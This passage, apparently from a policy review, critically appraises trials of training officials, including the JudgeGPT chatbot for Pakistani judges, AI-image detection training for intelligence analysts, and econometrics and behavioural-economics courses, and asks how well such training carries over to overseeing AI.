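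2024 was also an unusual year, with the number of cases closed nationally jumping from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, far more than 487 judges could account for. The method subtracts the average rise from every district, but closed cases in a large district that grew at the national rate would still rise by much more than the average. If large districts also had high exposure, the estimate of JudgeGPT's effect would include some of that growth.

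The data also seem to contain a mistake. Exposure is a share of judges, so it can't be more than 1, but the paper's summary statistics list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48. Either the table describes a different variable or the calculation is wrong. When the researchers replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges and included all their controls, the effect was still positive but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

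Finally, the effect looks too large. If training a fifth of the judges raises a district's output by 6.3%, each trained judge must be resolving about 32% more cases. An average district has about 20 judges, so this comes to roughly 450 extra cases per trained judge in 2024, or 45 for each month after the course began. From March to August, these judges each had about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT, so each conversation would have had to produce more than four extra resolved cases. This is possible, because a judge can reuse a good template, but it is hard to believe.

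JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the 6.3% estimate shouldn't be used for budgeting. The registration listed the number of cases resolved only as a secondary outcome, to be studied "if and when" the data became available. The claim that courts save about $38.50 for every dollar spent on JudgeGPT calls for the same caution, because it depends on the 6.3% estimate and leaves out the wages of the people who built and maintained the chatbot.

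### Appeals and the quality of rulings

Mehmood and colleagues looked in appeals and the text of rulings for signs that faster courts were making worse decisions.

At median exposure, appeals fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. The fall is too small and uncertain to count as an improvement, but there is no sign of a rise. The recorded appeals went to other judges within the trial courts. Appeals to the High Courts, and reversals there, may take years to show up. Nearly all of the recorded appeals were civil, about 460 per district each year compared with 10 criminal ones, so they are very weak evidence about criminal cases, which made up more than half of all cases.

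The researchers used GPT-5-mini to compare the written quality of rulings each judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for the targeted group and 42% for the comparison group. This difference was not quite statistically significant and was based on only 259 judges. Readability, length and the number of legal references hardly changed, and the researchers found no clear change in gender or religious bias. The later rulings by judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that a detection tool classified as AI-generated.

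An AI grader may favor prose that another AI has polished. To check the grader, which was GPT, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of rulings without knowing which came first. They agreed with the grader 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The grader was therefore about as reliable as a lawyer, though 73% agreement between lawyers is not a very high standard.

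The choice of rulings is a bigger worry. When they registered the study, the researchers expected to randomly sample 50 rulings from before the training and 50 from after it. They instead collected rulings that judges submitted as part of the course, and judges may have handed in their best work. A well-written ruling can also reach the wrong result, and neither the lawyers nor the AI tried to establish whether the results were right.

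The trial's ethics appendix warns that AI access without targeted training may reduce the quality of rulings. People who cite this warning should be careful, because the estimate for the access group is positive and too imprecise to support a conclusion in either direction.

### Intelligence analysts and AI-generated images

After a small earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had looked at the bridge, delaying 32 services. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses this incident to explain why officials need to recognise such pictures, and tests whether half an hour of training helps.

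The participants were 32 intelligence analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images before the training and another 40 after it. All the images showed people, in portraits, full-length shots or groups, and about half were AI-generated. During the training, an expert showed the analysts 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones and pointed out typical faults, such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and shadows that fall the wrong way. The real images contained ordinary camera and compression flaws, so that analysts would learn not to treat every oddity as proof of a fake.

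Every analyst took the training, so the study has no untrained group. Instead, the researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B, and randomised the order in which analysts saw them. Some saw set A before the training and set B after it, and the others saw set B first. This allows a comparison, on the same images, between analysts who had been trained and those who had not yet been.

Kamali and colleagues report that the training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They put the gain at 14 points for real images and 4 for AI-generated ones, and stress that their training, unlike earlier training, mainly helped people recognise real photographs. But these figures seem to come from a mistake in the analysis.

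If the true gain from training is T points and set A is S points easier than set B, accuracy changes by T − S for analysts who start with set A and move to the harder pictures, and by T + S for those who start with set B. The average of these two changes is T, the effect of training, but the study reports their difference, 2S, which depends only on how much easier set A is.

Accuracy rose 1 point, from 72% to 73%, among analysts who started with set A, and 10 points, from 68% to 78%, among those who started with set B. The reported 9 points is the difference between these gains, and their average is 5.5 points. Readers can do the same calculation for each kind of image using the study's published results.

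| Images | Before training | After training | Gain | Gain the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 64% | 67% | 3 points | 14 points |
| AI-generated | 77.5% | 85.5% | 8 points | 4 points |
| All | 70% | 75.5% | 5.5 points | 9 points |

Other results in the study support the smaller figure. Kamali and colleagues report that analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 points, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. The three gains average 5.5 points, and the groups were of similar size, so the overall gain can't be 9. In a separate analysis, which averages over the two orders correctly, analysts became significantly better at telling real photographs from AI-generated images. They also shifted slightly towards answering "AI-generated", which doesn't fit the idea that the training mostly helped them to accept real photographs.

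The training therefore probably worked, mostly by helping analysts to spot fakes. It didn't make them noticeably more suspicious of real photographs, which is a good result. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with computer-generated faces, which Kamali and colleagues cite, training made people nearly 20 points better at detecting fakes but 5 points worse at recognising real faces.

Some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone had already judged 40 images before the second test. The researchers tested analysts immediately rather than weeks later. The images came from 2024 versions of programs such as Midjourney and Adobe Firefly, and an analyst who has learned to look for badly drawn hands may be unable to spot AI images once the programs draw hands well.

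Even after the training, analysts called about a third of the real photographs fake. This matters more at work than in the test, because most pictures an analyst sees are probably real. If 50 out of 1,000 images were AI-generated, trained analysts would catch about 43 of them but also flag about 314 real photographs, so only 12% of the flagged images would be fake. An office that knew this would treat a flag as a reason to look for the picture's source, not as proof that the picture is fake.

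The analysts also rated their confidence in every answer. These ratings could have shown whether the training improved the analysts' calibration or just made them more confident, but the study doesn't report any results from the ratings.

### Using AI and overseeing it

Most of these outcomes concern how officials use AI.

| Outcome | What it shows about using AI | What it shows about overseeing AI |
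|---|---|---|
| Willingness to adopt AI, and digitisation funding | A workshop can raise or lower both | That officials can be swayed, not that they choose better |
| How often judges used JudgeGPT | Targeted training leads to much more use | Nothing |
| Which tasks judges gave it | Judges can learn to prefer safer tasks | A little, since they acted on a warning about reliability |
| Cases resolved | Courts may become faster | Nothing |
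| Appeals and written quality | No sign of harm so far | Nothing |
| Telling real images from fakes | Not about using AI | Some skill at one question that AI evidence raises |

Of these outcomes, the image test is the closest to oversight and the only one with a right answer for every item. A judge ruling on a disputed photograph is making an oversight decision, and training in spotting fakes would help. But the judge also has to weigh where the picture came from, who had a reason to fake it, and how often the detection software used by one side's expert is wrong. Half an hour of practice at checking hands and shadows doesn't prepare a judge for those questions.

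None of the three trials scored participants on an oversight decision. This would have been fairly easy to add to the JudgeGPT trial, because the researchers had 580 judges in three randomly assigned groups and were already setting homework. They could have asked every judge to assess two expert reports on a face-recognition match, one based on an independent test with images like those in the case and the other on the manufacturer's own accuracy figure. They could then have compared how much more weight each group gave to the report based on the independent test.

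## Trials of other training and briefings for officials

The trials of AI training didn't test whether officials became better at telling strong evidence from weak. Trials of courses on statistics, behavioural economics and policy evaluation have come closer to testing this. If officials can't learn to weigh evidence about school health or tax collection, where the facts change slowly, a short course is unlikely to teach them to weigh evidence about AI. Even if they can, their decisions may not change, and the skill may not carry over to AI.

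### A statistics book by lottery

The most informative of these trials took place at the academy that trains Pakistan's elite civil servants. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes teaching about 200 officials, whom it calls deputy ministers, the methods economists use to work out what causes what. The officials were new recruits who had just entered service through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year, although a World Bank blog post, *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, says they were "definitely not at the beginning of their careers".

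In October 2020, each recruit chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an undergraduate introduction to cause and effect in statistics by the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book. A lottery then decided which book they got. Recruits had a 60% chance of getting the statistics book if they asked for it, and an 85% chance of getting the self-help book if they asked for that. By comparing recruits who had made the same choice, the researchers could separate the effect of the statistics book from the effect of wanting to read it.

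Participants in both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book and one applying it to their jobs. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and the writers of the best essays won vouchers worth $80 to $150. In March 2021, each group met online to hear the winners present their essays, watch a half-hour lecture by an author of their book and discuss it.

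About six months after the training, the recruits took the academy's regular exams, which the researchers hadn't designed. The statistics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the self-help group in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. The groups did not differ in teamwork. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.8 puts the average member of the statistics group above 79% of the other group. The margin of error in a trial of this size is about 0.3, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. These exam results, unlike self-ratings, show that the learning itself lasted for months.

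### How the recruits used a study

In May 2021, the researchers asked the recruits to choose between deworming schoolchildren in the town of Kuchlak and installing computer labs in their schools. Officials of similar rank faced the same choice at the time. Both groups initially guessed that deworming would raise children's later earnings by about 5%. The researchers then showed everyone a short summary of a randomised trial that had followed children for 20 years and found a rise of 13%.

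The statistics group moved their estimates towards 13%, while the self-help group's estimates hardly changed. The share of the statistics group who chose deworming rose from 40% to 80%, although the researchers had suggested that everyone choose the computer labs. The change came from people whose first estimate was below 13%, as one would expect if they were responding to the finding rather than trying to please the researchers.

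The recruits also said how much public money they would spend on different kinds of evidence. The statistics group would spend about $5,000 to $8,500 more than the self-help group on the results of a randomised trial, and about a third less on data that simply compared schools with and without deworming. The two groups put the same value on advice from senior officials.

These answers suggest that the recruits had learned which kinds of study to prefer. But everyone saw only one study, which was randomised and had a positive result, so someone who believed anything labelled "randomised" would have responded the same way as someone who could assess the study. The summary also contained a mistake that a careful reader could have caught. According to the summary, dewormed children got up to three additional years of schooling, but the published study, by Hamory and colleagues, refers to two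 or three additional years of deworming. Researchers also disagree about how much mass deworming helps, so it is debatable how much an official should change their mind after reading one short summary.

The effect seems to have lasted into the recruits' jobs. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022), a conference abstract, reports that a year after the training the recruits were twice as likely to choose policies backed by randomised trials, and recommended three times as much funding for them. Slides from a later talk with the same title (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) report no effect on renovations of schools and orphanages, for which the recruits had seen no such evidence, so the course didn't simply make people ask for more money.

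The funding result is less secure than the exam results. The trial's registration, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), lists the effect on deworming policy as a hypothesis. But the researchers filed the registration in December 2022, six months after the conference for which Mehmood had written the abstract, so the hypothesis can't count as a prediction made in advance.

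### The missing experiment with tax officers

Mehmood and colleagues wrote in their slides that it "remains to be seen" whether the training helps officials distinguish between types of evidence. They had designed a second experiment to find out, which comes closer than any other study in this literature to testing judgement directly.

The participants were Pakistani tax officers, half of whom got the econometrics training and half an unrelated course. A second lottery decided which of two one-page handouts each officer received. Both handouts said that sending reminder letters to taxpayers increases tax collection, but one described a randomised trial and the other a study that found only a correlation. Chen and colleagues predicted that the training would lead officers to send more letters if they had read about the randomised trial, but not if they had read about the correlation.

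Suppose 40% of untrained officers send letters whichever handout they get. If 60% of trained officers send them after either handout, the training has made them more responsive to studies in general. If 60% send them after the handout on the randomised trial and 40% after the one on the correlation, the training has taught them to tell the two kinds of evidence apart.

The experiment would also show that good judgement doesn't always lead to the best result. Reminder letters seem to work, so an officer who rightly distrusts the weak study might collect less tax than a colleague who believes it.

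In January 2023, the researchers had data on 230 officers but had not yet analysed it. They don't appear to have published the results since. Mehmood's website doesn't list a paper on either experiment, though it includes only a selection of unfinished work. The results might have been disappointing, or the researchers might have been busy with other projects, such as JudgeGPT.

### A behavioural course with 25,000 registrations

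The Inter-American Development Bank offers policymakers in Latin America a free online course in behavioural economics, the study of how people's decisions depart from the standard economic model. The course takes four to five hours a week for four weeks, with a quiz after each part. In *Debiasing policymakers*, Rojas and Scartascini (2025) randomly assigned people who registered to take a short test either both before and after the course or only after it.

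People who had finished the course scored 0.6 standard deviations higher than people who had not yet started it, or roughly one more right answer out of five. The abstract mentions about 25,000 participants, but the result comes from the 5,664 of 25,189 registrants who finished the course. The comparison is fair because both groups consist of people who eventually finished, but it provides no evidence about the other three-quarters of registrants.

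The gains differed greatly from question to question.

| Question | Change in the share who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Which bonus scheme for teachers works best (taught in the course, not counted in the score) | +41 points |
| Which message would best persuade parents to prevent anaemia | +34 points |
| Which message on social distancing is least effective | +29 points |
| Which Covid measure uses behavioural economics | +15 points |
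| How many triangles are in a picture | +3 points |
| Whether to take $170 later or invest $100 at 10% a month | +1 point, not significant |
| Which of two disease programmes saves more lives on average | −2 points, barely distinguishable from zero |

The course helped most with the question it had taught and a good deal with others that used the same ideas, but it didn't help with calculations. The answers about the disease programmes are the most worrying for anyone who hopes such a course improves policy decisions in general. One programme would save 300 of 600 people for certain, and the other had a 40% chance of saving all 600, or 240 on average. Nearly half of the people who had just finished the course on biased decisions chose the second.

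Some of the larger gains may also reflect agreement with the teachers. The "right" message about anaemia tells parents that thousands of local children get their micronutrients and warns that neglecting treatment makes children's health worse. Behavioural economists would expect this message to work, but it would take an experiment to show whether it works better than the alternatives in a particular country.

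Among people who took the test twice, the share who counted the triangles correctly rose by 11 percentage points. The gain was only 3 points in the randomised comparison, so most of the rise probably came from having seen the picture before. For the test as a whole, however, the two methods gave almost the same result.

Everyone took the final test as soon as they finished, and Rojas and Scartascini say that they did not study whether the gains lasted.

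### Two British trials

The British government has run two small randomised trials of its own training. In July 2025, its Evaluation Academy trained civil servants to teach policy evaluation to their colleagues. The course lasted five days over two weeks. In the first week, experts taught the participants the material and coached them on presenting it, and in the second the participants taught one another. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) reports a trial with 118 people, of whom 63 got a place and 55 waited for a later course.

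| Outcome | Effect of the course | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in teaching evaluation | +0.84 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.92 |
| Colleagues they would ask for advice | +8 people | 1.25 |
| Score on a knowledge test | +3 percentage points, not significant | 0.22 |

Confidence rose about four times as much as knowledge, and the gain in knowledge may have been zero.

The Evaluation Task Force attributes the weak result on knowledge to the participants already knowing a lot, since the course was only open to people with experience of evaluation. This is partly convincing, but they had answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly beforehand, which left plenty of room to improve. The testing conditions may also have hidden some learning. The course group took the final test in silence with an invigilator, while the waiting group received it by email and could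 have looked up the answers. The course was also meant to prepare people to teach, so raising their confidence about teaching was one of its aims, whether or not their knowledge improved.

The other trial tested the Digital Excellence Programme, an online course from Apolitical, the company behind the Government AI Campus, for senior civil servants. Participants took three modules of three to five hours each, on data, digital services and "AI confidence". According to the consultancy ICF's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial*, the course group rated their own attitudes and behaviour higher than the comparison group did, averaging 153.9 against 144.8. They also scored higher on the AI module's questions, at 51.6 against 48.2, but did not rate their own productivity any higher.

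Drop-out makes even the positive results doubtful. Of the 158 people who signed up, 115 answered the final survey, 47 from the course group and 68 from the comparison group. If the groups were about equal at the start, roughly 40% of the course group dropped out, compared with 14% of the comparison group. Those who gave up on the course probably got the least from it. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation of the Digital Excellence Programme for senior leaders* (2025) says the results "are not definitive", and the trial was mainly meant to test whether a larger one was feasible.

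### Economics for judges

In December 2025, about 180 Pakistani judges attended a four-hour online course in economic reasoning, spread over two days. Kayani and Shah (2026), in *Strengthening Judicial Independence*, randomly assigned half of the judges to take a multiple-choice test of "judicial rationality" before the course and the other half to take it afterwards.

Kayani and Shah describe the result in three different ways. Their abstract says the training had a positive impact. Their introduction says the data did not establish a significant effect, although scores rose slightly. Their policy brief on the same trial says the effect was significant "in at least one of the estimated models". They scored the test with three statistical models, and a real effect should not depend on the choice of model, so the fairest summary is that four hours of teaching had no clear effect.

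They nevertheless recommend economics training at all of Pakistan's judicial academies, partly because judges who did well on economic reasoning also did well on legal reasoning. That correlation is weak support, because able judges may do well on any test, and teaching them one subject may not improve the other.

Between 1976 and 1999, nearly half of all US federal judges attended short economics courses run by the Manne Economics Institute. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu studied their rulings. According to Kayani and Shah's summary, judges who had attended used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. Mehmood and colleagues cite an estimate from the same research that the training explains up to 30% of the American judiciary's recent shift towards economic conservatism. Judges were not randomly assigned to the courses,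 so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But it covers decisions with real consequences over many years, which no trial of training for officials has matched.

None of these changes is necessarily an improvement. Striking down more agency rules makes a judge right more often only if the additional rules were unlawful. The harsher sentences are a warning that a short course can have a lasting influence even if its lesson is too simple. In a simple economic model, longer sentences deter crime by making the expected punishment more severe. Many criminologists now think that the chance of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. A judge who learned the simple model in 1985 could have applied it for decades.

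The best evidence that the rulings improved is a 2011 study by Baye and Wright, which Kayani and Shah also describe. It covered 714 antitrust cases from 1996 to 2006 and found that parties appealed less often against judges who had taken economics courses, after accounting for the judges' experience and political affiliation. Those judges' rulings may have been better reasoned, or the losing side may have expected the appeal judges to agree with the ruling, which is plausible when so many federal judges had attended the same courses. To tell whether the rulings were better, experts would need to assess them without knowing which judges had been trained.

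### Briefings instead of courses

A course gives officials skills to use on later decisions, while a briefing gives them information for a decision they face now. Briefings are cheaper and can also change officials' decisions.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, and changed their beliefs after hearing them. In a second experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters.

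Unlike the self-help group in Pakistan, these mayors responded to research without a course in statistics. They valued studies with larger samples more, so they already had some sense of what makes evidence strong. But they valued studies from rich and poor countries equally. That could be a mistake if a policy's effect depends on local conditions, though for some policies the country may hardly matter.

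The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran similar experiments in a US state legislature. He randomly chose which legislators received policy research or a staff briefing about particular bills, then checked which bills they co-sponsored. The information influenced their choices. Co-sponsorship shows that a briefing persuaded legislators, but it doesn't show whether the bill deserved support.

Only one of the large briefing experiments was about AI. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some of the emails told a story and others offered expert information. Legislators engaged with the stories as much as with the expertise. The experiment measured engagement by actions such as clicking on a link, which show interest rather than belief. It suggests that a vivid account of one chatbot's victim can interest a legislator as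 much as a careful study of thousands of users. An official who gets both needs to know how to weigh them, and that is hard to teach in an email.

The mayors' experiment has the same gap as the deworming exercise. The research on reminder letters was sound, so the mayors were sensible to respond to it, but nobody tested whether they would have resisted an equally confident briefing based on a bad study. Officials who readily act on short summaries are easy to mislead as well as to help.

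### Length, practice and follow-up

The courses differ in length, in how much practice they gave and in how long the researchers waited before measuring the effect.

| Course | Length | Practice with feedback | When measured | Effect on tested knowledge or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometrics, Pakistan | A book, two essays and an online session | Marked essays, prizes and discussion | About six months later | 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations |
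| Behavioural economics, Latin America | Four weeks, part-time | Quizzes | At the end | 0.6 |
| Evaluation Academy, UK | Five days | Coaching and teaching practice | At the end | 0.22, not significant |
| Digital Excellence, UK | 9 to 15 hours, plus live classes | Quizzes | At the end of the trial | Not tested |
| Economics for judges, Pakistan | Four hours | None described | At the end | No clear effect |

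The shortest course showed the least benefit, and the two with clear gains took weeks of work. This fits the common-sense view that people need time and practice to learn a way of thinking. But five courses are too few to establish a pattern, especially as they taught different subjects to different people and used different tests. The Evaluation Academy offered five full days and plenty of practice without producing clear gains, but its participants mostly practised teaching, while the test covered evaluation methods.

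The largest gain appeared in the trial with one of the longest delays, but the recruits were still at the academy during those months and took eight-week workshops in public policy and research methods before the exams. Someone who has read a book on causation will probably get more out of a class on regression. The trial therefore shows that the training worked as part of a longer education. A legislator who attends a three-day boot camp and then returns to other work may forget much more.

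The recruits also had unusually strong reasons to study, because their marks affected where the government would post them and the academy's director had set the assignments. Senators are not graded on their training, and even in the Digital Excellence trial, where participants had volunteered, only 45% of the course group said they had practised what they learned in their work.

New recruits may also be unusually open to persuasion. In a related trial, *Altruism in governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024), researchers taught junior Pakistani ministers that empathy is useful. The ministers' altruism rose by at least 0.4 standard deviations, and their blood donations doubled when blood banks asked for their exact blood type. As in the AI workshops, officials moved toward what the researchers had chosen to teach.

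### How much carries over to AI

A course in econometrics covers several ideas that officials need for overseeing AI, including selection, which occurs when the people or cases in a comparison differ from the start. Suppose a company tells a regulator that hospitals using its AI system make fewer errors than other hospitals. An official who has read *Mastering 'Metrics* should ask whether well-run hospitals were more likely to buy the system. Asking about the comparison group would also help an official assess the claim that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of bar exam candidates.

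But both successful trials suggest that training helps less the further a task is from what people were taught. In Latin America, the gains fell from 41 points on the question taught in the course to zero on the calculations. In Pakistan, they fell from 0.8 standard deviations in research methods to 0.5 in public policy and zero in teamwork. Interpreting an AI safety test is probably somewhere between these extremes. An official trained in econometrics may well notice a bad comparison group, but is unlikely to ask whether the test questions were in the model's training data, because that problem has no close equivalent in a study of deworming.

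Some lessons could do harm if officials apply them too rigidly. The Pakistani recruits learned to value randomised trials more and correlations less, which is right for judging whether a policy raises earnings. But much of the important evidence about frontier AI takes other forms, such as incident reports and demonstrations. A demonstration that an agent can break into a network, for example, needs no comparison group. An official who waited for a randomised trial before acting might ignore the best available warning.

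Facts about AI also go out of date much faster than anything these courses taught, so an official could remember every fact from an AI course and still be badly wrong about what AI can do. Loss aversion and selection bias are the same now as when the courses began. By contrast, ICF reports that participants in the Digital Excellence trial wanted an update to the AI module, which dated from 2023. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will roughly triple in six months, which is how long the Pakistani recruits waited for their exams, and grow tenfold in a year, which is how long it was before their funding recommendations.

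The trials therefore offer more hope of teaching officials lasting methods, such as checking a comparison, than of keeping their knowledge of AI current through a course. Briefings suit facts that change within months, because an adviser can send a new one each time. But officials then depend on whoever writes the briefings. A course in methods might protect them against a misleading briefing, and the unpublished experiment with tax officers would be the first good evidence on whether it does.

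Researchers could test directly, and at low cost, whether statistics training transfers to AI. An academy that already divides its recruits between a statistics course and an unrelated one could add two questions to the final exam. The first would describe hospitals that chose to buy an AI system and now make fewer errors, a problem that the statistics course covers in another setting. The second would describe a model that scored highly on a test that had been online for years before the model was trained. If the statistics group did better than the other group only on the first question, officials would need separate teaching about how AI tests go wrong.
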